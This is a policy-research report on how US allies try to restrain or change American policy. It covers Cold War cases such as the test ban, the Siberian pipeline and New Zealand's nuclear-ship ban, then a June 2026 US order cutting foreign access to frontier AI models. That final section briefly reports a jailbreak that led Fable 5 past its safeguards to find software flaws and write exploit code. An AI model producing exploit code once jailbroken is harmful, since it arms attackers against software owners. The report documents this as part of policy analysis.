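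In the first crisis, President Kim Young-sam initially thought the American approach to North Korea was too soft. As war became more likely, his government resisted a rapid build-up of American troops and agreed to pay most of the cost of the 1994 nuclear agreement. In the second crisis, South Korea sent troops to Iraq despite opposition at home, which gave the Bush administration a reason to soften its position in the talks. In 2017 President Moon Jae-in insisted that nobody could take military action on the peninsula without South Korea's consent. His officials also kept in close touch with the White House. By one account, his national security adviser phoned his American counterpart on as many as 20 days in a month.

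Peh and colleagues consider whether domestic politics explains this behaviour, since South Korean progressives generally favour engagement with the North. Their best evidence against this explanation is the first crisis, when Kim Young-sam, a conservative, changed course as the danger rose.

The study gives good reason to think that South Korea tried to restrain the United States, but the authors deliberately don't address whether it succeeded. They chose crises in which South Korea was active, so there is no comparison with one in which it stayed passive. The United States did not attack in any of the three, but it might not have attacked even without South Korea's efforts. For 1994, the authors also credit former president Jimmy Carter's visit, American awareness of what a war would cost, and North Korea's calculations.

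### Why arms sales often fail to buy influence

Selling weapons to a weaker state does not always help a strong state restrain it, even though the buyer needs spare parts and maintenance for years. Jennifer Spindel's *Arms for influence?* uses American archives to trace two Cold War relationships that show this. In one, Taiwan used its record as a loyal ally to get weapons that American officials were reluctant to provide.

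When the United States began to approach China in 1971, Taiwan's leaders complained of abandonment and warned that European allies were watching. Henry Kissinger thought the United States did not need Taiwan, but worried how other friendly countries would react to a sudden reversal. In December 1972 Washington let Taiwan build F-5E fighter jets, which it had been requesting for a year and a half. Arms sales to Taiwan rose from $139.4 million in 1977 to $209 million in 1980, even though they complicated talks with China.

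Pakistan made similar complaints with much less success. It had criticised the American war in Vietnam and signed several agreements with China, so it could not present itself as a wronged friend. Its threat to move closer to China did not work either, and the United States placed an arms embargo on it after its 1965 war with India. But when Jordan hinted in the 1960s that it might take Soviet weapons, American officials felt they had to arm it. The threat of moving closer to a rival, which Snyder's theory treats as a source of leverage, therefore had mixed results in these cases.

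Spindel concludes that leverage comes from the patron's concern for its reputation among its other allies. With so few cases, it is hard to rule out that other differences between Taiwan and Pakistan explain the outcomes. Taiwan got the jets, but in 1979 the United States still recognised the government in Beijing and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan. Similarly, a loyal ally that complained about losing access to American AI models might regain access without changing how American companies develop the models.

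### What citizens want from an unreliable ally

Leppo also ran a survey experiment on how an unreliable patron affects opinion in the weaker country. South Korean adults read about a small Country B and its powerful ally, Country A, bound by a treaty much like South Korea's with the United States. Some respondents read that Country A had just elected a leader who ran a chaotic, dishonest campaign and thought alliances valuable only as far as they served Country A's interests. Others read that the winner was committed to the alliance, or was a re-elected incumbent who talked only about domestic policy. Leppo analysed 642 responses after removing inattentive and incomplete ones.

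The unreliable leader reduced trust in the alliance and increased support for renegotiating it, for less military integration, and for limits on Country A's right to station troops. Leppo had expected these respondents to want more precise treaty terms as well, but they did not. Perhaps they thought better wording would be of little use with a leader they distrusted.

Across all three groups, 88% of respondents agreed at least slightly that Country B should build up its own military, and 68% that it should renegotiate. The experiment cannot show which part of the description mattered, because the unreliable leader was also described as divisive and dishonest. The timing was also unusual, because South Korea's president had declared martial law in December 2024 and respondents probably had Donald Trump in mind.

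In AI, less integration would mean using fewer American models in government and running fewer shared testing programmes. That would increase a middle power's influence if Snyder is right about dependence, but reduce it if Risse-Kappen is right about contacts.

### Restraint that leaves no record

If an ally privately persuades its patron to drop a plan early enough, no crisis follows and the episode never enters a crisis dataset. A failed private objection may also leave no public trace, so nobody can tell whether the datasets make restraint look more or less successful than it is. Archives can fill some of the gap, but slowly. Spindel worked with documents that were mostly about half a century old.

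None of these studies measures influence over technology policy. Hwang acknowledges that allies try to restrain more than military responses, including economic policies and nuclear development. A comparable study of AI would need a list of safety choices, some of which an ally had objected to and some not. It would need nearly 400 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40%, which is roughly the size of Hwang's effect. The handful of frontier developers will take years to make that many major release or testing decisions, so for now individual cases will provide better evidence.

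## Historical cases: allies who tried to change a superpower's policy

American allies openly opposed American policy several times during the Cold War. Britain wanted the United States to stop testing nuclear weapons. West European governments wanted to finish a Soviet gas pipeline despite American sanctions. New Zealand wanted to keep nuclear ships out of its ports without leaving its alliance with the United States. Historians can now read what officials in Washington said privately about some of these disputes, which makes it easier to judge whether an ally changed anything.

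The British case most resembles frontier AI because two superpowers led in a dangerous technology, people in other countries were exposed to the fallout, and a weaker ally of one superpower asked it to hold back.

### Britain and the nuclear test ban, 1958–1963

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) collects declassified American documents on what followed. President Eisenhower was interested in a halt, but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed the weapons, and the Pentagon wanted to go on testing. In March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was stopping its tests. In August Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the other two countries did the same, and negotiations on a permanent ban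 began in Geneva that October.

The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wanted a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but he also wanted a better British bomb. Eisenhower agreed to give him American weapons designs, partly so that Britain would join the suspension of testing. Allied opinion also mattered more generally. In April 1958 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that the United States could lose allies as important as Japan, Germany and Britain if it refused to take arms control measures.

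The hardest problem in the Geneva talks was how to detect secret nuclear tests. Instruments could detect most explosions in the air, but a small underground test looked much like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans therefore wanted the right to send inspectors into the Soviet Union. Hans Bethe, a physicist who advised the White House, expected the British to accept much weaker controls than the Americans would.

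Macmillan had mixed success with Eisenhower. In January 1959 the AEC's chairman, John McCone, proposed banning only atmospheric tests until the verification problem was solved. Dulles turned this down because he thought the world would blame the United States if the talks then collapsed. McCone tried again in March, when Macmillan was in Washington and Dulles was in hospital. Macmillan objected that countries seeking their first bomb could still test underground. Eisenhower nevertheless offered the Soviets an atmospheric ban in April. Macmillan supported him, but Khrushchev rejected the offer.

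The best evidence that Macmillan influenced Eisenhower comes from March 1960. The Americans had proposed a ban on underground tests above a certain size. The Soviets accepted, provided that everyone also suspended smaller tests while scientists worked on detecting them. McCone and the Pentagon opposed a suspension that nobody could check, but Macmillan, who was about to visit Washington, strongly favoured it. Eisenhower accepted a one-year suspension despite McCone's and the Pentagon's objections. Burr and Montford judge that Macmillan's support was "not necessarily determining" but made it harder to reject the Soviet offer outright. State Department officials were making a similar case, citing international opposition to testing. The leaders hoped to settle the remaining issues at a summit, but it failed after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May.

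#### Christmas Island

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961. In a letter to Macmillan dated 5 September, President Kennedy explained a decision he had already made to resume underground tests. He delayed a decision on atmospheric tests. American planners hoped to hold those on Christmas Island, a Pacific atoll under British administration, so Macmillan could refuse them the site. In papers collected by the advocacy group ICAAD, a State Department official noted that the Americans would have to convince British leaders that the tests were necessary.

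But the island was replaceable. Other papers in the ICAAD collection show American preparations in Nevada and at Johnston Island. The United States also claimed Christmas Island, according to *Dispute Over Atoll* (1961), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*.

The British Cabinet agreed in principle on 18 January 1962 to lend Christmas Island to the United States for nuclear tests. It set out its terms in the *Memorandum Prepared by British Embassy, January 19*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The Cabinet welcomed Kennedy's interest in a disarmament initiative and promised that neither government would block tests the other thought militarily necessary, so Britain gave up its veto before the first test took place. Macmillan expected Parliament to ask who would make the final decision, and he wanted the answer "obscured so far as possible".

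Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* finds that British ministers gave in and agreed to resume testing mainly to support the United States. They were very reluctant, and neither the military nor the atomic scientists pushed hard for tests. Britain also got to test underground in Nevada. Refusing the Americans would have put both the partnership and the use of the test site at risk, so a threat to refuse would have been hard to believe.

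#### How many inspections?

Each side's offer changed several times. The figures below, from Burr and Montford and from the leaders' letters, are for yearly inspections on Soviet territory.

| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | None, from November |
| Winter 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Spring 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| 15 July 1963 | Ready to settle for a treaty without inspections | None |

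In the *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16* (1963), Macmillan estimated the chance that different numbers of inspections would catch a secret test. He assumed that instruments would record about 25 unidentifiable events a year in the Soviet Union. If one of them was a secret test and inspectors visited *k* events at random, their chance of picking the right one would be *k*/25. This gives 28% for seven inspections, 20% for five and 12% for three, close to the rough odds in his letter.

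A country that was developing a weapon would probably need several tests. If three of the 25 events were secret tests, the chance of visiting at least one of them would be

1 − C(22, *k*) / C(25, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* events from *n*. Seven inspections would then have a 65% chance of including a test, five a 50% chance and three a 33% chance. Inspectors might still find nothing when they arrived, although good intelligence could help them choose better than at random. Macmillan thought that even modest odds would deter the Soviets, because they had so much to lose from public exposure.

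British pressure may have helped reduce the number of inspections the Americans wanted, but there was also a technical reason. Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. By 1962 an American research programme, Project Vela, had found that fewer earthquakes there could be confused with explosions, so the Americans needed fewer inspections for the same confidence.

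Macmillan may also have made the bargaining harder. He admitted to Kennedy that in a 1959 conversation in Moscow he had casually mentioned figures from twelve down to three. Khrushchev later treated this as a British proposal, and it may have encouraged him to wait for the lowest figure.

#### Macmillan's initiative in 1963

By March 1963 the test-ban talks had stalled, with the United States asking for seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offering three. Macmillan sent Kennedy a thirteen-page letter suggesting several ways forward, including a summit and sending an emissary to Khrushchev, perhaps the diplomat Averell Harriman or the president's brother Robert. The British ambassador, David Ormsby Gore, then got a meeting with Kennedy that few foreign governments could have arranged. It was off the record and lasted 33 minutes, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial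 Note* on the letter.

In *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, Kennedy replied that he thought Khrushchev was too busy with China and economic problems to make another concession, and that a sudden new offer on numbers might backfire. He suggested a joint letter instead. It went to Moscow on 15 April, and in it the two leaders offered to send "very senior representatives" to talk to Khrushchev directly (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). In June Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow, and he soon chose Harriman to lead the American side.

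The envoy is the clearest case of a British idea appearing in American policy. Macmillan proposed sending one before the Americans adopted the idea, and he suggested the man who eventually went. Still, special envoys are common in diplomacy, and other people were also trying to break the deadlock. The American editor Norman Cousins had met Khrushchev secretly several times, and some of his language appeared in Kennedy's conciliatory speech of 10 June. James Goodby, the American official who drafted the joint letter, later wrote an essay for the Hoover Institution that used the negotiations to show what a small arms control agency could do inside the American government.

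Britain had little freedom once the talks began. Harriman reported in the *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* of 12 July that Macmillan would instruct the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, to support the American position in any disagreement. Harriman would discuss China with Khrushchev alone.

#### Why the ban was only partial

On 2 July Khrushchev called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. An *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian records that he withdrew his offer of two or three inspections on 15 July. Harriman and Hailsham said their governments still preferred to ban all tests, and then accepted the partial ban. The treaty needed no inspectors because it left out underground tests.

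The Americans might not have been able to deliver a full ban anyway. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, opposed one, and their testimony could have defeated it in the Senate. They accepted the partial treaty on conditions that included continued underground testing, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19.

The treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, which Macmillan had listed as one of the main benefits of a ban. It did not achieve his larger aim, and the superpowers kept developing weapons through underground tests. Twenty-five years after the negotiations, William Waldegrave, a British minister, wrote in a United Nations periodical that for Macmillan's government the partial treaty represented the failure of larger hopes.

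#### How much of this was British influence?

Risse-Kappen counts the test ban among the cases in which consultation gave allies real influence. *Cooperation within nato* (Bures 1997), a master's thesis on the Korean War, the Suez crisis and the test ban, also concludes that Britain and France had more influence than most analysts assume. Bures attributes this influence partly to unity among the allies but more to their coalitions with groups inside the American government. The one-year suspension of 1960 fits this account well, since Macmillan and the State Department wanted much the same thing. Their agreement also makes the British contribution hard to measure, because Dulles had defeated McCone's first proposal without British help.

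The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers and increased their interest in a test ban treaty. It cannot by itself explain the treaty's date, because Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial ban until late spring 1963.

Soviet policy explains the timing better. Khrushchev's quarrel with China was getting much worse in the summer of 1963, and Harriman cabled from Moscow that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign, to isolate China. Kennedy had his own reasons too. He feared a Chinese bomb and the spread of nuclear weapons generally, and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, advised him in 1962 that a full ban would probably favour the United States because it was ahead. Kennedy might well have signed the same treaty without Macmillan.

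The letters of 1962 and 1963 show more specifically what Macmillan asked for and what he got. In the *Letter From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan* of February 1962, Kennedy said he would give a speech on 1 March and begin atmospheric tests around 15 April. Macmillan asked for more time. The Office of the Historian notes that he then proposed a joint appeal to Khrushchev and supplied a draft. In April, in a message preserved in *Telegram 5441 to London, April 12*, he objected to a plan to fire missiles with live nuclear warheads, arguing that dummy warheads would be enough and that the Soviets would copy a live test. In January 1963 he wrote to ask to join American talks with the Soviets that had started without Britain.

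| Date | Macmillan's request | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 1962 | Delay the speech by a day or two | Kennedy spoke on 2 March, one day late |
| February 1962 | Delay the tests until 3 May | They began on 25 April |
| March 1962 | Send Khrushchev a joint appeal | Kennedy agreed |
| April 1962 | Fire no missiles with live warheads | The US Navy fired one in May |
| January 1963 | Let Britain join the talks | Kennedy agreed the same day |
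| March 1963 | Explore a settlement at about five inspections | Kennedy made no new offer |
| March 1963 | Allow countries to carry over unused inspections | Kennedy liked the idea |
| March 1963 | Send an envoy to Khrushchev | Kennedy agreed to offer one |

Kennedy mostly agreed to requests about procedure and refused those that would have limited American weapons tests or committed him to a specific number. This supports the prediction that junior partners succeed more often when the patron has to give up little. The list is short, and it leaves out anything Macmillan asked for by telephone or in person.

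### The Siberian gas pipeline, 1981–1982

In the early 1980s West European companies had contracts to supply equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. The Spectator (1982) reported that at least eight countries wanted the gas. It put the British stake at 3,200 jobs and £134 million in contracts, and noted that West Germany, Italy and France could lose far more.

The United States tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe after Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981. It first blocked American exports, including General Electric rotors for the compressors that European firms were building. In June 1982 President Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that made the equipment under American licences. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that French, British, Italian and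 German companies defied the ban. Their governments backed them. France ordered its firms to deliver, and Britain invoked a law that let ministers forbid companies to obey foreign trade orders.

The American government responded by cutting off a French firm and the French subsidiary of an American company from all American products and technology. Within days it reduced the penalties. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. softens ban* quoted Treasury Secretary Donald Regan as saying the original penalties had been too sweeping.

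Reagan lifted the sanctions in November and, in a message to Thatcher, called the settlement a victory for the alliance (*Reagan letter to Thatcher*, 1982, Thatcher archive). The allies had agreed to study alternatives to further Soviet gas contracts, tighter controls on high technology and common rules on credit. The European governments' concessions therefore concerned future policy. They kept the pipeline, which began operating about two years later.

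Joint refusal worked partly because it needed little coordination. In the earlier worked example, a supplier that left the coalition kept its sales while its partners lost theirs. In the pipeline case, by contrast, a European firm that obeyed Washington would have lost its contract, so each government had a reason to hold out whatever the others did.

It still helped the allies that there were several of them. Punishing one French company did the United States fairly little economic harm, but punishing major engineering firms in four allied countries would have taken much of American suppliers' business away. Some of the firms at risk were also American-owned.

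American officials were also asking Europeans to accept losses that they would not impose on their own farmers. Reagan had kept a campaign promise by lifting an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union. The online journal Riddle argues that this reluctance to share the costs undermined American credibility and doomed the sanctions.

The best rival explanation is opposition inside the United States. In an oral history for ADST, a former American energy diplomat remembered a "huge and bloody" fight within the administration before it approved the June measures. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Russian Gas Pipeline Could Pose Danger to Europe*, which summarises a New York Times report, American oil and gas companies also disliked the sanctions, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to lift them. The article treats the companies' role as decisive.

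These explanations overlap. European defiance made the sanctions more expensive, which strengthened American opponents' case against them. An improvement in Poland is a weaker explanation, because Reagan still described the Polish people in his letter as suffering under martial law.

The Europeans were defending a decision about their own companies and energy supply, so they only had to carry on. An American order that a Dutch company stop selling chipmaking machines to China would raise a similar issue. A European demand that an American developer delay a model would be different, because European governments cannot delay it by ignoring Washington.

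### New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships

New Zealand elected a Labour government under David Lange in July 1984. The party wanted to keep nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships out of the country because it thought they made New Zealand a Soviet target. It also hoped to renegotiate the ANZUS treaty with Australia and the United States to remove its nuclear aspects, according to Young (1986). Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, says that many and perhaps most New Zealanders wanted both to be nuclear-free and to stay in the alliance.

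The American navy would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons. This conflicted with New Zealand's demand for an assurance that each visiting ship carried none. In early 1985 the United States asked to send the destroyer USS Buchanan, and Lange's government refused on 4 February (NZHistory, *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*).

The United States cancelled a joint naval exercise. Paul Wolfowitz, then a senior State Department official, warned that New Zealand would lose "influence and access" in Washington on trade, according to a contemporary newspaper report in the Papers Past archive. In 1986 Secretary of State George Shultz said that the United States would no longer extend its security responsibility to New Zealand. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to New Zealand's Challenge to Western Security in the South Pacific*, a hostile account from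 the time, quoted his statement with approval. New Zealand still wrote its ban on nuclear ships into law in 1987.

New Zealand had little to bargain with. Pentagon officials told the same newspaper that the port visits mattered as a symbol of unity but were militarily unimportant. American ships could easily go elsewhere. New Zealand was also far from any likely enemy, so losing the American guarantee was less frightening than it would have been for South Korea or West Germany. This made it easier for New Zealand to keep the ban, but also for the United States to drop New Zealand.

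The United States punished New Zealand mainly to warn its other allies. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Free New Zealand After Panetta Comes Calling* quotes an Australian view that Washington was worried about Australia and particularly Japan, and that cutting military ties with New Zealand sent both a strong enough signal. Leslie Gelb, a former State Department official, wrote at the time that the United States had to "hold our allies' feet to the fire". The Federation of American Scientists' *In Warming US-NZ Relations, Outdated Nuclear Policy Remains Unnecessary Irritant* cites his remark as evidence that the punishment was a warning.

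Concern for its reputation among other allies had led the United States to sell jets to Taiwan, but the same concern made it less willing to compromise with New Zealand. A patron can tolerate an exception for one small ally, but it may refuse if it expects larger allies to ask for the same thing.

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the removal of tactical nuclear weapons from American surface ships. New Zealand is unlikely to have caused this decision. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and Bush wanted Moscow to withdraw similar weapons. The removal would have settled much of the dispute with New Zealand, but the navy still refused to confirm or deny whether its ships carried nuclear weapons, and for years it sent no ships there.

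In 2012 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta visited New Zealand and the United States eased its restrictions on military ties. New Zealand's defence minister said that the country's ban on nuclear ships "remains unchanged", the Federation of American Scientists reported. In 2016 a conservative New Zealand government admitted the destroyer USS Sampson after judging for itself that the ship complied with the law.

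New Zealand kept its policy, and the United States eventually stopped punishing it. Persistence helped because both main parties had come to support the law, so the Americans could no longer expect a new government to repeal it. But the cut-off may still have achieved its main purpose of deterring other allies. Neither Australia nor Japan adopted a similar law and enforced it against American ships, although they might not have done so even without the cut-off.

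### South Korea's five techniques

South Korea depended on American troops for its survival during the Korean War, yet President Syngman Rhee resisted American plans to end the fighting. *The Influence of Small States upon the Superpowers* (1975) examines five ways his government tried to influence the United States and ranks moral suasion as the most effective. Public calls for assistance and for cooperation against the common enemy also worked. Policy proposals designed for bargaining advantage and refusals to cooperate were the least effective.

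Rhee's boldest refusal came in June 1953, when he released anti-communist prisoners of war to break up the truce talks. The armistice went ahead the following month. South Korea did get economic aid, a larger army and a security treaty, but these may not have been given just to win Rhee's cooperation. *Gratuity or Tyranny* (1973), another study of the Korean alliances, notes that American officials had started work on all three by April. They may have expected trouble from Rhee, but their stated reasons included the need to enlarge the army before an armistice froze its size.

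The ranking supports the view that appeals to shared values can work better than threats. However, it comes from a single war, and the effective techniques were mostly used to ask the United States to do more of what it was already doing. Moral suasion might have been less effective if Rhee had used it to try to stop the armistice.

### What separates success from failure

| | Dependence on the United States | Unity | Control of something it needed | Access to its leaders | Result |
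|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | High: weapons designs and a test site | Alone | Christmas Island, which was replaceable | Very close | Some effect on procedure; no full ban |
| Western Europe | High for defence, low for the pipeline | At least four countries | Their own firms' deliveries | Regular | Sanctions lifted, in return for joint studies |
| New Zealand | Moderate | Alone | Port visits of little military value | Lost much of it | Kept its ban; changed little in American practice |
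| South Korea | Almost total | Alone | Cooperation with the armistice | Close but tense | Aid and a treaty; armistice went ahead |

The results depended less on how much each ally relied on American protection than on how much it stood to lose in the dispute itself. Western Europe relied heavily on American forces and still won, perhaps because Washington was never likely to withdraw them over a gas pipeline. Britain could have lost its nuclear partnership by refusing to let the United States use Christmas Island, while European governments would have lost contracts by giving in.

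Access helped Britain present its ideas to Kennedy, but he rejected the ones that would have required him to give up a lot. Unity seems to have helped the Europeans in the pipeline dispute, although that was also the only case in which American companies faced large losses from their own government's policy. With four cases and at least as many possible causes, nobody can tell how much each cause contributed.

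The allies also wanted different things. Western Europe and New Zealand wanted to continue their own policies, and Washington had to find a way to stop them. Britain wanted the United States to give up something it could do without British help. A middle power that wants American laboratories to test more or develop AI more slowly is in Britain's position, so the pipeline case is probably too encouraging a precedent.

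Famous cases are a poor guide to how often allies succeed. Suppose allies made 100 serious attempts to change American policy and succeeded in 20. If historians wrote about 16 of the successes and 8 of the failures, readers would think that allies usually win. Private successes that leave no record bias the sample the other way. If historians wrote about only 2 of the successes and 40 of the failures, allies would seem almost powerless.

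Both biases are likely here. The test ban became famous because it ended in a treaty, which encourages writers to look for people to credit, while the New Zealand dispute is known because the alliance broke down.

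## A natural test in June 2026: the United States cuts off foreign access to frontier models

In June 2026 the American government barred foreigners from two frontier models for 18 days, with no exception for allies. Unlike the Cold War disputes, this one concerned frontier AI. The companies published accounts of what happened, with dates, but most of what outsiders know about officials' motives comes from unnamed sources in the press.

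### How partner countries gained access and lost it

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They received it through Project Glasswing, a programme to fix important software before attackers could exploit it. The UK AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States with early access, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

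American officials were uneasy about wider access from the start. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos access to 70 companies, as The Next Web reported in *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. A group of unauthorised users had already gained access to the model the day Anthropic announced its limited release.

On 2 June, after several weeks of talks with the government and others, Anthropic announced a much larger expansion. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. The countries included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Digital Today lists Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and a government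 internet agency as the Korean members.

The EU also nearly gained access. Anthropic offered it in early June after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It is less clear whether the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, used the model that month. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes ENISA in one place as still in talks and in another as already having access. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, so in June it probably had only an offer.

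On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm Greenberg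 Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known time the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model.

### Why the American government acted

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. The administration says Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic did not respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

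A Washington Post account, summarised in The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, explains better than a jailbreak why the order singled out foreigners. An American could use the same jailbreak. The government had approved 111 organisations for Mythos 5 and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Anthropic took several days to name them, and officials began to consider export controls. The added organisations reportedly included a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China.

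Tom's Hardware, citing Wired, identifies the company as SK Telecom. SK Telecom had only seven employees in China, but other companies in its parent group have large interests there. Anthropic withdrew SK Telecom's access as soon as the White House asked, before anyone threatened export controls, so this dispute cannot be the whole explanation either.

If the Korean connection did contribute, this case complicates Snyder's idea that an ally gains leverage by hinting that it might drift towards its patron's rival. Here the mere suspicion of Chinese ties seems to have made American officials less willing to share.

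Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). That history may have made officials quicker to act. But within two weeks they were also restricting a model from Anthropic's main competitor, with which they had no such quarrel.

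### Was OpenAI barred or asked to wait?

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting the release at the government's request and that this kind of process should not become the default.

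OpenAI was therefore asked to wait, and it agreed. A White House official later insisted that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026) and pointed to President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which rules out compulsory licensing of AI models.

The request was still hard to refuse, because two weeks earlier the government had forced a competitor's best products off the market. OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The legal difference between a request and an order hardly mattered to most foreign customers, who had to wait either way.

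### How the restrictions ended

The government relaxed the controls on Anthropic in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. The institutions' foreign employees could use it too. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over when its foreign Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5 back.

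| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 9 June, to the public | 9 June, to Glasswing partners | 26 June, to about 20 companies |
| Withdrawn | 12 June | 12 June | Never |
| Wider American access | 1 July | 26 June, for listed institutions | 9 July |
| Wider foreign access | 1 July | Still under discussion on 30 June | 9 July |

According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

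Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company promised American officials earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for their research.

Many middle powers would like concessions of this kind. The American government got them in 18 days because it could stop a developer from selling its product. However, some of the commitments built on nearly two years of earlier cooperation. The new classifier may also add little safety if weaker models can do what it blocks.

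### What allied governments said and did

The allies seem to have had no warning. On 14 June, two days after the order, the European Commission was still working out what it meant for European users. A day later, South Korea's science ministry was still confirming the facts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*. The timely consultation that Risse-Kappen expects among democratic allies apparently did not happen. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, later told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*) that trusted partners should be part of the process and should not have controls imposed on them.

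Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that a single anonymous source close to Trump had told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but this close working relationship did not protect British users.

The EU's first public response was mild. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission then held talks with the White House and sent a delegation to the United States to plan a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. On 1 July Regnier told Axios that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".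 He did not say that American officials had asked for changes to EU law in return for access, but the Commission evidently thought it needed to rule out such changes.

G7 leaders met in France from 15 to 17 June. On the first evening, some of them raised with Lutnick the idea of a "trusted partners" scheme that would give allied countries or companies access to advanced American models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. President Macron called the order "strictly nationalist", but thought it good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models. He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed, the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026).

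Macron also argued that nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). In a less ambitious joint statement, the summit's leaders asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the risk of relying on a single provider. Japan's position is less clear. Andrea Renda, a researcher in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members, including Japan, were "quite annoyed and upset", but this is an outsider's impression.

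South Korea's memory chips gave it the clearest means of retaliating. Experts urged the government to use its place in the chip supply chain, according to The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026). The government responded publicly by offering more cooperation. On 18 June, with the ban still in force, it signed an agreement with Anthropic on AI safety and cybersecurity, as described in OraCore's *South Korea and Anthropic deepen AI safety ties* (2026). In July, President Lee Jae Myung held a summit in San Francisco with leading American AI companies. He promised to make South Korea part of an "irreplaceable" AI supply chain, according to Nguyen's *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains* (2026).

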